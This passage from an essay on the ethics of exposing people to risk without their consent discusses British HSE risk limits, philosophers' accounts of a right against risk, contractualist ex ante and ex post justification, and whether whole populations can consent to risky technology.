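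Control is the most difficult of these characteristics to separate from choice. In 2013 the correlation between involuntariness and controllability was −0.80, so participants generally thought they had less control over risks they had not chosen. Involuntariness was less strongly correlated with dread and catastrophe, at 0.39 each. These correlations may have grown over time, since involuntariness went mainly with unfamiliarity in 1978 but about equally with unfamiliarity and dread in 2013. A better test would compare people who differ only in whether they chose the risk, such as a passenger who books a flight for a holiday and one whose employer orders them onto the same flight. Both would face the same potential catastrophe and have no control over the plane.

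Neither study included AI, but pollsters have since asked the public about it separately. The ranking of the original 30 items by perceived risk changed little in 35 years, though participants came to see nuclear power as much more familiar. Other new technologies may also come to seem more familiar over time.

### British limits for workers and the public

Regulators have to set risk limits even though the psychology is unsettled. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) treats a risk of death of about 1 in 1,000 a year as the most that any large group of workers should face for much of their working lives. For a member of the public living near a hazardous plant, the limit is 1 in 10,000 a year. HSE considers a risk of 1 in 1,000,000 a year or less "broadly acceptable" for both groups. When it revised its 1988 document in 1992, it also adopted a stricter benchmark of 1 in 100,000 a year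 for people living near new nuclear power stations.

HSE based its limit for workers on the risks they already accepted. Only fishermen and small groups such as divers, helicopter pilots and demolition workers faced a risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year. HSE reasoned that the limit for the public should be at least ten times stricter, and noted that the result matched the average risk of dying in a traffic accident. The lowest figure is about the same as the risk of being electrocuted at home, a risk that does not usually change how people behave.

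HSE gave three reasons for treating workers and the public differently: workers know about the risks, they have some choice about them, and the public includes people especially vulnerable to harm. Only the second reason is strictly about choice. A child living near a nuclear plant might need more protection than an adult worker even if the child could consent.

The factor of ten between the yearly limits for workers and the public is a judgement, not a measurement of what people want. It matches the ratio in the American launch rules between workers at neighbouring sites and the public, and is far smaller than Starr's 1,000. Over a lifetime the gap is smaller still, because neighbours may be exposed for longer than workers. A worker who faced the maximum risk for 40 years would have about a 1 in 25 chance of being killed by it, while a neighbour who faced the public maximum for 80 years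 would have about a 1 in 125 chance.

Few people come close to either limit. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), which extended the approach beyond nuclear power, reports that 1 in 14,564 workers in mining and quarrying died in accidents at work in the year to spring 2000. Even when a risk is below the limit, employers must reduce it further wherever reasonably practicable. HSE's inspectors use this approach to evaluate risks, according to a web page that HSE updated in July 2024.

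HSE sets a separate limit for catastrophes. An accident at a major industrial site that would kill 50 or more people should have less than a 1 in 5,000 chance of happening each year, however small the risk to any one neighbour. This is clearer than Starr's single comparison because a regulator can be strict about disasters without claiming that their victims had less choice than the victims of smaller accidents.

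### Tolerating a risk and consenting to it

HSE calls a risk "tolerable" when people live with it for the sake of some benefit and trust that someone is controlling it properly, but still want it reduced if possible. It adds that a risk may be tolerable to society even if some people would not consent to taking it or having it imposed on them.

Starr's method does not distinguish people who accept a risk from people who are merely exposed to it. He estimated that conventional electric power caused about four deaths a year for each million-kilowatt power station, and used the figure as a standard for judging nuclear power. Some of the people who lived near the older stations may have thought the electricity worth the danger. Others may have stayed because they could not afford to move, or because nobody had told them that the smoke was harmful. Even if Starr's estimate was right, the accident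 statistics would count both groups in the same way. And even if all of them had willingly accepted coal smoke, that would not mean they had agreed to radiation.

The limit for workers has a similar weakness, because HSE based it on what workers ordinarily accept. If poverty had driven more of them into dangerous jobs, the same method would have produced a looser limit. Miller and Joffe's objection to basing research limits on other dangerous activities applies here too.

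People's dislike of a risk does not settle what regulators should do either. Linnerooth-Bayer (1993) asks in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?* whether officials overreact to unlikely but frightening dangers, such as nuclear accidents, and do too little about voluntary ones, such as driving and smoking. If a regulator could prevent either one death from radiation or two from car crashes for the same money, choosing the radiation because people dread it more would mean one more death. The case for spending more on radiation is stronger if its victims could not have avoided it, because they could then object that they had no choice, as well as that they were afraid. It therefore matters whether people object to the lack of choice or only to the prospect of disaster, and the surveys cannot yet show which.

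But the moral importance of consent does not depend on the results of those surveys. Suppose a poll found that 95 per cent of the people living under the prototype's flight path would accept a 1 in 500,000 risk to their homes. That would be good evidence that the risk is reasonable, but it would not give the aircraft's maker anyone's permission. The people who said yes were only telling a pollster what they would accept, and the other 5 per cent said no. If the maker may fly over their houses anyway, something other than their consent has to justify it.

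## When it is permissible to expose others to risk without their consent

Most risks that people impose on one another are so small that nobody asks permission. Smith (2024), in *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right against Risk Imposition*, gives the example of a man whose toaster has some chance, perhaps one in billions, of starting a fire that kills his neighbour. If the neighbour has a right not to be put at risk, the man violates it whenever he makes toast, and so does anyone who drives or heats a house. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis, because people who respected such a right could do almost nothing.

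Denying that anyone has a right against risk leads to a different problem. In a case from Bowen (2022), *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, a woman goes into her sleeping housemate's room and plays Russian roulette on her. The gun does not fire, and the woman never does it again. If the housemate never finds out, the woman has neither injured nor frightened her, so without a right against risk, it is hard to say which of the housemate's rights the woman violated.

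Nozick asked in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) how small the probability of a harm must be before imposing the risk no longer violates anyone's rights. He thought believers in natural rights had no principled answer. If stealing even a pin violates its owner's rights, it seems arbitrary to say that a small enough chance of killing the owner does not. The philosopher Peter Railton also doubted that theories of natural rights could deal with risk.

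Judith Jarvis Thomson addressed the dilemma in *Imposing Risks* (1983). In one of her examples, she turns on her stove and by a freak accident causes her neighbour's death. Thomson held that it was permissible to turn on the stove, but that she ought not to have caused the death. Critics reply that these claims cannot both be true. Even if they can, they do not explain how the woman wronged her housemate, whom she did not kill.

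### Whether a risk that comes to nothing wrongs anyone

A right against risk would be easier to defend if being at risk were itself a harm. It might be a harm because people want not to be at risk, and frustrating their desires is bad for them. Bowen replies that people usually want to avoid risk only because they do not want to get hurt, much as a skier wants snow only in order to ski. If the skier stays at home all winter, the snow does him no good. Similarly, a risk that injures nobody does not frustrate the desire that matters, which is to avoid getting hurt.

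The legal philosopher John Oberdiek argues instead that risk reduces people's autonomy by closing off options. If someone hides a trap in a field, others lose the option of walking there safely, even if none of them tries. Bowen points out that this does not fit the case of the sleeping housemate, since it is hard to name an option she lost. It would also be wrong to play Russian roulette on a baby, who has no autonomy to reduce.

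These objections are persuasive, but they do not excuse the woman, because people can wrong others without harming them. A hospital clerk who reads a neighbour's medical file out of curiosity, and never tells anyone, still wrongs the neighbour by violating their right to privacy. The right against risk could also be one that people can violate without harming anyone.

The woman might also say that there was never any risk, because the bullet was not in line with the barrel. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, Oberdiek criticises Thomson for relying on the actual facts, which people learn only afterwards. He would judge a risk by the evidence a reasonable person would have after taking reasonable care to investigate. This is a better standard for people who must decide before they know the outcome. It means that an aircraft maker cannot excuse a reckless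 flight over a town by saying that the wings held, or that nobody had inspected them.

### A right that small benefits can outweigh

McCarthy (1997), in *Rights, Explanation, and Risks*, accepts that everyone has a right against every risk of harm, including the risk from a toaster. If rights were absolute, this would forbid almost every action, but he denies that they are. Suppose a man needs a little of someone else's medicine to save his life, and the owner is away on holiday. He may take it, but he must compensate her afterwards. McCarthy concludes that people may infringe a right if the resulting good sufficiently outweighs the burden on the person who holds the right.

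McCarthy measures the burden of a risk by multiplying the size of the harm by its probability. A passing driver who imposes a 1 in 10 million risk of death therefore needs only a slight benefit to justify it. Speeding needs a much better reason, such as getting a badly injured passenger to hospital. If the benefits cannot justify a risk, as when a scientist wants to expose someone to dangerous radiation in an experiment, only that person's consent can justify it. Even when the benefits are great enough, whoever imposes the risk should ask first unless asking would be unduly difficult, as it often is when a tiny risk falls on a very large number of people.

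This sliding scale fits many cases, but very safe games of Russian roulette are a problem for it. McCarthy imagines someone who drives in the country every Sunday for pleasure, which imposes a 1 in 1,000,000 risk of death on a man who lives near the road. Most people would permit this, but they would not permit the driver to get the same pleasure by using a million-chamber gun to play Russian roulette on the man, although the risk and the benefit are the same. McCarthy suggests that intentions could explain the difference, because the player intends to impose the risk, while the driver only foresees it.

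Smith tests that explanation by changing the intentions. Suppose the man's toaster is broken, and someone offers him toast if he will play a very safe game of Russian roulette on his neighbour. He wants only the toast, but playing still seems almost as bad as doing it for fun. Now suppose he does not want toast and uses his toaster only in the hope of endangering the neighbour. His motive is nasty, but the neighbour would hardly be justified in breaking his fingers to stop him. Intentions therefore do not seem to explain the whole difference.

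Another objection is that McCarthy makes rights too easy to override, since wanting toast is reason enough. This disagreement may be largely verbal, because the view that the neighbour has no right against such tiny risks also permits making toast. An advantage of McCarthy's view is that it requires some justification for every risk, so a man who could make his toaster safer without giving anything up would have to do so.

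### Drawing a line at high risks

The obvious alternative is a right against only risks above some threshold. British regulators do something like this when they call a risk of death of 1 in 1,000,000 a year "broadly acceptable", though they set that figure as a policy and not as the limit of anyone's rights. Smith supposes for the sake of argument that the threshold is 1 in 500,000, which is each household's risk from the prototype in the earlier example. If the player put one bullet into one of 100,000 six-chamber revolvers and picked a revolver at random, the neighbour's risk would be 1 in 600,000, which is below the threshold. A threshold that permitted the flight over the town would therefore also permit this game.

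Thresholds also let people escape responsibility by spreading a danger widely. In an example from McCarthy, a man wants to get rid of a poisonous chemical without paying for safe disposal. If he dumps it in a pond, his neighbour will face a 1 in 100,000 risk of death. If he pours it into a river, a million people will each face a 1 in 1,000,000 risk. With a threshold between those two risks, dumping it in the pond violates a right and pouring it into the river does not. But the expected number of deaths is 0.00001 for the pond and 1 for the river. If the risks are independent, there is about a 63 per cent chance that at least one person will die if he uses the river.

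A regulator can solve this problem by limiting the total risk as well. The river would just meet the FAA's limit on the risk to each individual from a rocket launch, but would exceed its collective limit by a factor of 10,000. None of the million people has a right to the collective limit, so it makes sense only if either the total matters in addition to each person's right or, as McCarthy thinks, many small claims can add up to a strong one.

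Smith keeps the threshold but applies it to how abnormal the harm would be instead of how improbable. If a toaster kills a neighbour, her death needs an explanation, such as a gas leak or faulty wiring. If a game of Russian roulette kills her, no further explanation is needed, because the bullet had to be somewhere. Her death is a normal result of the game however many revolvers there are, just as any set of numbers is a normal result of a lottery. Smith therefore proposes that people have a right against an action if harm would be a fairly normal result of it.

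This explains the roulette cases better than intentions do, but it would be a poor guide to dangerous machines. When a prototype with a 1 in 100 chance of crashing crashes, investigators look for a special explanation and usually find one, such as a cracked wing spar. The crash might therefore count as abnormal, and the risk as low, even though the probability was high. Smith allows that people might have a right against improbable but normal harms as well as one against probable harms. For most new technology, the right against probable harms would matter more.

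### Paying for the risk

Nozick considered three ways a society could treat a risky act: ban it, permit it if whoever does it compensates anyone they injure, or permit it if they pay everyone they endanger. He thought paying everyone would be fairer than simply letting people impose risks on one another, but enormously expensive to administer. He would let compensation replace prior consent only where getting consent is impossible or very costly, for example because nobody can tell in advance who the victim will be. A factory owner who endangers one known neighbour should therefore negotiate with that neighbour first.

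McCarthy compares paying people for being exposed to a risk with compensating them only if they are harmed. Suppose someone faces a 1 in 10 risk of losing 100 dollars. If they care only about the average result, 10 dollars now is worth as much to them as a guarantee of 100 dollars if the loss occurs. The guarantee is much easier to manage, because nobody has to estimate the probability or find everyone at risk. With a 1 in 10,000 risk, it also requires payment in only 1 of every 10,000 cases on average. This explains why careful drivers owe no compensation to the pedestrians they pass, but may owe a lot to one they hit.

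A guarantee is worth little if the person who gives it cannot pay. It also works badly for very small losses that fall on many people. In Nozick's example, a polluter does 20 cents' worth of damage to every person in the United States, so nobody has enough reason to sue, even though the losses would total 60 million dollars across 300 million people. Nozick suggested letting lawyers sue on behalf of the whole public.

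Death is the hardest case for compensation, because the victim cannot receive the money. Nozick suggested that living people could sell the right to any payment for their deaths. A company might buy many such rights, and each seller would get some money at once. He admitted that this would not fully compensate the people who died.

Banning a risky activity can also be unfair. In Nozick's example, a person with epilepsy might drive for a lifetime without hurting anyone. Nozick thinks that if others forbid him to drive for their own safety, they should compensate him for the disadvantage, for instance by paying for taxis. Warren (2026) argues in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State* that Nozick's case for a minimal state, which included this principle, fails at every step. But the principle is plausible by itself, and Nozick limited it to activities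 that matter in almost everyone's life. So residents near a factory would owe its owner nothing for banning an unusually dangerous process, and a town would presumably owe an aircraft maker nothing for keeping a prototype away.

### Returning the risk

Driving might be permissible because drivers endanger one another about equally. In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972), the legal scholar George Fletcher used this idea to explain liability for accidents. He argued that people should pay for an injury if the risk they imposed on the victim was greater than, and different in kind from, the risks the victim imposed on them. A pilot injured in a mid-air collision must show that the other pilot was negligent, because each endangered the other in the same way. A family whose house is hit by a falling aircraft need not prove negligence, because they did not endanger the pilot in any comparable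 way.

Fletcher was explaining who should pay, but another legal scholar, Charles Fried, used a similar idea to explain which risks are permissible. As Nozick describes it, people would agree to a system in which each of them may impose ordinary risks of death on the others, because each gains the same freedom. Nozick objected that children who die from those risks never get to use that freedom. Those children gain nothing from the fact that every adult faced the same danger as a child.

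Equal risks are also not enough to make an activity permissible. If two housemates secretly played Russian roulette on each other, the risks would be equal, but both would be acting wrongly. The risks don't always have to be equal, either. A woman who never drives does little to endanger motorists, but she has no obvious complaint against the careful drivers who bring her food and medicine. Whether they may expose her to risk seems to depend on her getting something worthwhile from the practice that endangers her.

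The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson makes that benefit a condition. He thinks everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk, but others may override it if the exposure is part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. This is stricter than maximising total expected benefit, which, as *Risk Ethics* points out, makes no moral distinction between exposing oneself to a serious danger for some gain and exposing someone else to it for the same purpose.

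Hansson's condition permits most ordinary driving, since almost everyone benefits from roads. It forbids the man from poisoning the river, because the people downstream get nothing from the money he saves. It also gives a town a reason to refuse the prototype if only distant passengers will ever benefit from it. If the residents will benefit too, that counts towards justifying the risk.

It is hard to decide what counts as the system. If it is defined too broadly, almost any risk would be permissible. A factory owner could argue that industry as a whole has made the neighbours healthier and richer, and that the leaking pipe behind their houses is part of industry. It would be better to ask whether the neighbours could keep these benefits without the leak. If the owner could repair the pipe cheaply, the neighbours gain nothing from the leak, however much they benefit from factories in general.

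### Scanlon's test

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon also thinks that people should be able to justify their actions to each person affected. Under his theory, contractualism, an act is wrong if it would break rules that nobody could reasonably reject. Whether someone can reasonably reject a rule depends on how the burden it places on them compares with the burdens that other rules would place on other people.

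Scanlon compares these burdens one person at a time and does not add them together. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) gives the example of a rescuer who can either save Ann from a fatal illness or spare any number of other people a mild headache. On a purely additive theory, enough headaches would outweigh Ann's life, but on Scanlon's theory they never do, because no single person with a headache has a complaint nearly as strong as hers.

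This test is harder to apply to risks because a person's burden looks very different before the event than after it. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, considers people who live under a flight path and never fly. Parts occasionally fall off aircraft, so someone below will eventually be badly hurt, but nobody knows who.

Contractualists who favour ex ante justification look at each person's prospects beforehand. They discount the injury by its small probability, so each resident has only a weak complaint against air travel. Passengers would lose much more if nobody could fly, so these contractualists permit it. Those who favour ex post justification consider the harm that someone will eventually suffer. They do not discount it by its probability for each resident, because they expect it to happen to somebody. That person's complaint is stronger than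 any passenger's, so these contractualists would ban air travel unless something could be done about the harm.

### A million children and three vaccines

Johann Frick defended ex ante justification in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) with a case about a million children who will all die of a virus unless they are vaccinated. As Rüger describes the choice, one vaccine is certain to save every child but will permanently paralyse one of each child's legs. A second gives each child, independently of the others, a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1 per cent chance of dying. A third will fully protect 999,000 children but is certain to fail for 1,000 others, whom doctors can already identify by their genes.

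About 1,000 children would die with either the gamble or the genetic vaccine. Frick thinks doctors should prefer the gamble to the paralysing vaccine, and the paralysing vaccine to the genetic one. He argues for the gamble by considering a single child. For illustration, Rüger values a healthy life at 10, a life with one paralysed leg at 8, and death at 0. The child's expected value is then 8 with the paralysing vaccine and 0.999 × 10, or 9.99, with the gamble.

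A doctor who cared only about that child would choose the gamble. The same is true of each of the million children, so the doctor can tell them all, including those who will die, that the gamble was the best choice for them at the time. Nobody could honestly say this to the 1,000 children whose genes make the third vaccine useless.

On the ex post view, doctors should reject the gamble. With a million children, it is practically certain that at least one will die, and that child's complaint is much stronger than a complaint about a paralysed leg. On that view, the gamble and the genetic vaccine are also almost alike, since both lead to deaths. Frick thinks this ignores the difference between knowing that someone will die and knowing that a particular person will. Scanlon originally favoured ex post justification but changed his mind, crediting an earlier version of Frick's article.

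Rüger changes the case to show that ignorance should not matter so much. Suppose the doctors test every child for the gene and find exactly 1,000 for whom the genetic vaccine will fail, but then lose the records that identify them. As far as anyone knows, each child again has a 99.9 per cent chance of survival. On Frick's view, the doctors may now use a vaccine that they had to reject while they had the records, although the same 1,000 children will die.

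Rüger adds a case in which a villain has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes. He will either shoot into the one box with ordinary glass, killing Zeta, or shoot at the other 25, whose thicker glass will stop the bullets but break and disfigure the people inside. If the hostages are visible, both kinds of contractualist would save Zeta. If the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in the weak one, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in it. Suppose life with the disfigurement is worth 9.5 out of 10. Shooting the weak box then gives each hostage an expected value of about 9.62, and shooting the others gives about 9.52, so Frick would have to let the villain kill the person in the weak box. Rüger sees no reason why making the boxes opaque should change the right answer.

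The case is less decisive than Rüger suggests, because the hostages might disagree with him. Each would have better prospects if the villain shot the weak box. Rüger's objection is stronger against officials who could find out whom a policy will kill but would rather not know. Frick thinks it acceptable to give the genetic vaccine without identifying the children if a test would be very expensive. But he can still require officials to pay for a reasonably priced test, much as Oberdiek requires people to investigate before they act.

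*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* describes a case that raises a further problem. Officials can release a hazard over Florida, where a man called Bob Johnson will certainly lose a leg, or over California, where forty million people will each face a small risk of death. Suppose exactly one Californian will die. Each has only a 1 in 40 million chance of being that person, so on the ex ante view Johnson has by far the strongest complaint. The officials should therefore choose California, although this would kill one person to spare Johnson's leg. Frick's argument about the single child does not help here, because the Californians gain nothing from taking the risk.

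### What airlines owe an injured farmer

Endörfer objects to ex ante justification because of what it implies for people who are later harmed. Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies, loses an arm when part of an aircraft falls on his field. He and ten million others under flight paths each faced a lifetime chance of 1 in 1,000,000 of such an injury, so about ten of them will suffer one. Suppose 500,000 dollars would fully compensate for the injury. The airlines could pay that sum to each injured person, or pay everyone at risk 50 cents in advance and give the injured nothing more. Either way, they would expect to pay 5 million dollars in total.

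Before the accident, the two schemes are worth the same to anyone who cares only about the average result. Such a person would prefer the advance payment if the airlines raised it to a dollar. The ex ante view therefore implies that Jeb could not reasonably reject a rule that gave him a dollar in advance and nothing for his arm. Endörfer calls this callous, which seems right.

A defender of the ex ante view could say that people still have a duty to help an injured man. Endörfer replies that if this duty requires only a ride to hospital, it leaves Jeb far worse off than he need be. If it requires help worth $500,000, then even the ex post view allows the airlines to fly, because they will compensate for the harm. The ex ante view would then lose its main advantage, that it permits ordinary activities the ex post view seemed to forbid.

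Another reply is that most people would prefer insurance against losing an arm to a little extra cash. Endörfer answers that they would still choose a large enough advance payment instead, and mentions 10,000 dollars. His argument does not need a sum that large, which passengers could reasonably reject because paying it to ten million people would cost 100 billion dollars. A few dollars might satisfy people facing a 1 in 1,000,000 risk, and if many passengers shared the cost, none would pay much.

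A better reply draws on Nozick's remark that people could pool their advance payments to compensate whoever is injured. If Jeb could easily have bought full insurance with his 50 cents but chose to spend it, he has less to complain about. But leaving people to insure themselves would not protect a child, or anyone who had never heard of the danger, and it would be simpler for the airlines to insure everybody. So what airlines owe afterwards should depend on the injuries, even if prospects determine whether people may fly.

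Paying for injuries afterwards does not make every risk permissible. Endörfer imagines someone who loads five bullets into a six-chamber gun, aims at another person's legs and pulls the trigger, intending to pay for any injury. People could reject a rule allowing this because of how it treats them, however much they were paid. Railton similarly warned that compensation could become "a fee that frees one from the obligation of consulting others".

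When the foreseeable harm is death, which no payment can compensate for, Endörfer would usually forbid the activity. He makes an exception if it prevents more deaths than it causes, as when ambulances break traffic rules and kill one person but save two. Otherwise, he is willing to say that airlines should perhaps not fly over residential areas, and that builders should get permits only if nobody expects a worker to die. The restriction on building goes too far, because the workers have at least taken the job and might accept its dangers for higher pay. The restriction on flights is more plausible, because the people under the aircraft have not agreed to the risk.

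### The same small risk for 300 million people

Suppose a new technology would save each of 300 million people an hour of housework a week, but would also expose each of them to a one-time 1 in 1,000,000 chance of being killed. Nobody can avoid the risk, and requiring everyone's consent would give each person a veto. The expected number of deaths is 300, but faulty parts might kill people independently of one another, or a single failure might kill all 300 million at once, which would make it a shared-fate risk.

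| | Independent risks | Shared fate |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's chance of death | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Expected deaths | 300 | 300 |
| Likely number of deaths | about 265 to 335 | 0 |
| Chance that anyone dies | almost exactly 100 per cent | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Deaths if the single failure happens | does not apply | 300,000,000 |

If only expected value matters, and each death counts equally however many others die, the two forms of the technology are equally bad. Suppose society would pay 10 million dollars to prevent one death. Preventing 300 deaths is then worth 3 billion dollars, or 10 dollars a person in a population of 300 million. Saving each person an hour of housework a week for a year is almost certainly worth more than that, so on this view the technology should go ahead in either form.

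The ex ante view also permits both, because each person gains more from the saved time than they lose from a 1 in 1,000,000 risk. If some people never did housework, they would have stronger complaints, but these would still be tiny once discounted for the low probability of death. The number of people at risk makes no difference on this view. One person facing this risk alone would have the same complaint as each of the 300 million, although the expected deaths would fall from 300 to 0.000001.

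On the ex post view, the independent risks are very hard to justify. About 300 people will die so that others can do less housework, and none of the others would lose anything comparable if the technology were banned. No payment could make up for those deaths when the only benefit is less housework. If the technology prevented 3,000 deaths instead of reducing housework, the lives saved would outweigh the lives lost.

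The ex post view is harder to apply to the shared risk. Endörfer gives undiscounted weight only to foreseeable harm, and offers two tests for foreseeability. One is that each of *n* people faces about a 1 in *n* chance of the harm. The other is that at least one person is almost certain to suffer it. He treats these tests as equivalent, but even if the risks are independent, a 1 in *n* chance for each person gives only about a 63 per cent chance that anyone is harmed.

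When everyone shares the same fate, the two standards lead to opposite conclusions. Each person's risk is 300 times greater than 1 in 300 million, so by the first standard the deaths are foreseeable and the technology should not go ahead. By the second standard the deaths are not foreseeable, because there is only a 1 in 1,000,000 chance that anyone will die. The complaints could then be discounted, and the technology would probably be permissible. The second standard better fits the reason for ex post justification, which is that a real victim is almost certain to exist. But under that standard, it is harder to justify a technology that would cause about 300 scattered deaths than one that might kill all 300 million people.

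There is some reason to accept that result, because a shared fate is fair in one respect. Nobody profits from another person's death, whereas with independent risks everyone else enjoys a convenience that kills 300 people. But a failure that killed everyone would leave nobody to carry on what they had built. If those exposed were the whole of humanity, it would also prevent all later generations from existing, a loss that none of these calculations includes.

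Existing safety rules do not settle the matter either. The shared risk would be three million times the FAA's collective limit on expected casualties from a rocket launch. Yet it would fall well within HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for industrial accidents that kill 50 or more people. HSE did not write that limit for an accident that could kill a whole population.

Like the physicists' estimates for colliders, the figure of 1 in 1,000,000 may be wrong. If the true figure were 1 in 1,000, the independent version of the technology would kill about 300,000 people instead of 300, and everyone would soon know the estimate was wrong. If everyone shared the same fate, there would still be a 99.9 per cent chance that nobody died, and the developers might take their luck as evidence that the technology was safe.

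## Whether a whole population can consent

The technology that saved people housework at a 1 in 1,000,000 risk of death would be much easier to justify if all 300 million people had agreed to the risk. Each would have waived a claim, as the test pilot did, and the dispute over ex ante and ex post justification would hardly matter. Since the 1980s, some writers on engineering ethics have wanted companies and governments to ask the public for informed consent to new technology, as doctors ask patients.

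Hansson thinks informed consent cannot work for risks that fall on groups, though he allows that a company might obtain it from its own customers and employees. In *Informed Consent in Asymmetrical Relationships* (2016), Spruit, van de Poel and Doorn accept this distinction and study only purchases and jobs.

### Why the medical model breaks down

Unlike a surgeon, a company planning a chemical plant does not know whose consent to get, because who is at risk depends on the wind, the lorry routes and who moves into the area next year. It also depends on the plant's design. A taller chimney spreads the fumes more thinly over more people, so the company would have to choose a chimney before it knew whom to ask about it.

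Patients can also decide separately. If one refuses an operation, another can still have it. But acting on one resident's decision about a chemical plant imposes that decision on all the others. If the plant runs, people who refused it still breathe its fumes, and if it doesn't, people who wanted its jobs go without them.

Requiring everyone's consent gives each person a veto. Suppose each resident independently has a 99.9 per cent chance of agreeing to a project. The chance that everyone agrees is about 37 per cent in a village of 1,000 and about 1 in 22,000 in a town of 10,000. Some people might also refuse a project they liked in the hope of being paid to agree. *Risk Ethics* warns that a few such refusals could produce "a society of stalemates".

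Giving everyone at risk a veto is even harder to defend when doing nothing is also dangerous. Most existing nuclear waste sits in pools and casks at the surface. Burying it endangers people near the repository, while leaving it there endangers people near the power stations, who never agreed to store it indefinitely. If both groups had a veto, no option would be permissible.

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler discussed what consent can make legitimate in a 1985 essay on risky activities. Steigleder (2012), in *Risk and Rights*, cites it for a version of the problem of paralysis, which is that an unqualified right against imposed risks would drastically restrict everyone's freedom to act. Steigleder would exempt risks if prohibiting them generally would restrict people's freedom too much. That exemption covers using toasters and driving carefully, but a waste repository is not an ordinary exercise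 of anyone's freedom, so it is still unclear who may approve one.

Hansson's most important objection is that consent comes too late, when people can only accept or refuse a finished proposal. They may want a say in what the options are. A resident who dislikes a proposed incinerator might prefer a smaller one, another site or a recycling scheme, but can't express these preferences by signing or refusing to sign a consent form. Even if everyone were given a form, the company would still make the most important choices.

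### What patients have already accepted

In *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice*, Asveld (2006) sets aside the number of people affected and looks for other differences between medicine and technology. One is that patients seldom dispute what medicine is for, whereas people who opposed third-generation mobile phone antennas did dispute their purpose. They called the new antennas "games-antennas for addicted consumers" and said the older ones were good enough for messages. A consent form that listed only the radiation risks would not have addressed their main complaint.

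By the time a doctor asks for consent, the patient has already chosen to see a doctor and so has accepted the basic premises of medicine. People living near an antenna have not made a comparable choice.

The third difference is how well the risks are known. Companies test drugs under controlled conditions, and doctors prescribe them for definite purposes, so descriptions of their risks vary relatively little. The patient only has to decide whether the risk is worth taking, and is the best judge of that. But estimates of a technology's risk depend on assumptions about how people will use it and what might make it fail, and experts disagree about them.

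Asveld concludes that decisions about technology should involve a wider debate than medical consent does, but give each individual less power to decide. The case for a wider debate is convincing, but the case for giving individuals less power is weaker, because if experts' estimates rest on disputed assumptions, that is also a reason to give the experts less power. A better reason to deny each person the final word, which Asveld sets aside, is that the decision binds thousands of others.

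### Staying put and buying the product

One alternative to asking people is to treat their behaviour as tacit consent. John Locke argued in the seventeenth century that anyone who enjoys a country's protection, even by travelling on its roads, tacitly agrees to obey its government. David Hume replied that a poor labourer who speaks no foreign language has no real choice about leaving. He compared the labourer to a man who is carried aboard a ship asleep and is then said to accept the captain's authority because he does not jump into the sea.

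Staying can still come close to consent in favourable cases. Suppose a couple with plenty of money read a busy airport's accident record, then buy a house beside it because the danger makes the house cheap. They chose the risk and got something for it. Their neighbour, who was born there before the airport opened, did neither. If the airport relied on tacit consent, it would have to treat the two households differently, although they live under the same flight path. When a risk affects the whole population, nobody is in the couple's position, because there is nowhere else to live.

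Using a product is often a clearer choice. Spruit and colleagues consider engineered nanomaterials, whose tiny particles can have useful new properties and poorly understood dangers. Manufacturers have put them in goods from sports equipment to shoe polish. A customer who reads a clear label and can easily buy something else has most of what matters in informed consent. The customer may not know how dangerous the particles are, but trial volunteers also accept unknown risks.

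Spruit and colleagues argue that whether such consent is valid depends on the relationship between the parties, especially how dependent one is on the other, how close they are and whether they share interests. A factory worker may know far more than the customer about the particles but need the wage too much to refuse. Nor does a customer's purchase give consent on behalf of third parties, such as people who drink from a river that the particles wash into.

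Another version, which resembles Starr's method, infers consent to a new risk from people's acceptance of a similar one. Wong objects in *Consenting to Geoengineering* that this inference assumes people apply the same values in different areas of life and keep them over time. It also gives great power to whoever decides which risks are similar. An official who thinks a repository is as safe as a reservoir could announce that a village with a reservoir had already consented to a repository.

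### Payment and the Swiss repository survey

Offering to pay people for a risk can make them less willing to accept it, even though payment seems to respect their choice better by letting those who dislike the risk ask for more. In 1993 the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee tested this in Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss village being considered as the site of a repository for low- and medium-level nuclear waste. They interviewed 305 residents, and 50.8 per cent said they would accept the repository. When the interviewers added that parliament would pay every resident a yearly sum, ranging from about 2,175 to 6,525 dollars, support fell to 24.6 per cent. The interviewers then offered more to those who had refused, and only one person changed their mind.

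Frey and Oberholzer-Gee, who published the results in 1997, concluded that many residents had thought of accepting the waste as a civic duty, but saw it as a sale once money was offered. The generous offer may instead have made the repository seem more dangerous. Only about 6 per cent of respondents said it had, though people may not know why an offer puts them off.

Payment does not always reduce support. Kunreuther, Easterling and colleagues (1990), in *Public Attitudes toward Siting a High-Level Nuclear Waste Repository in Nevada*, surveyed 1,001 Nevadans and found that yearly payments did not significantly reduce opposition. Their willingness to accept the repository depended more on how serious they thought the risk to future generations was and whether they trusted the Department of Energy. In a later choice experiment, Bonev, Emmenegger and colleagues (2022) found that economic incentives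 could help overcome resistance to a nearby repository. In Switzerland, gfs.bern's *Proposed deep repository for radioactive waste currently enjoys majority acceptance* reports that 71 per cent of people in a 2023 survey approved of rewarding the host region, as long as the reward was not excessive.

Accepting payment for a risk counts as consent only if the person could have refused both the money and the risk. If every villager could do that, any one of them could block the repository, and the veto problem would return. If a majority accepts the money on behalf of the village, a woman who voted against the repository is paid but must live with the risk anyway. The payment may treat her fairly, but she has not agreed to take the risk in exchange for it.

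### What people would agree to

Hypothetical consent avoids giving each person a veto by asking what people would accept under suitable conditions. John Rawls, for example, imagined people choosing the principles of their society without knowing their own place in it, so that nobody could favour themselves. This approach still requires a justification that every affected person could accept, which is a valuable part of consent. But it gives up each person's actual decision, including the freedom to refuse for reasons others find foolish.

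The results also depend heavily on how the imagined people choose. People who wanted the best average result would accept the housework technology, but people who chose by the worst possible outcome, as Rawls's imagined people do when they choose principles of justice, would refuse it. A developer could therefore get hypothetical consent to almost any risk by imagining people bold enough to accept it.

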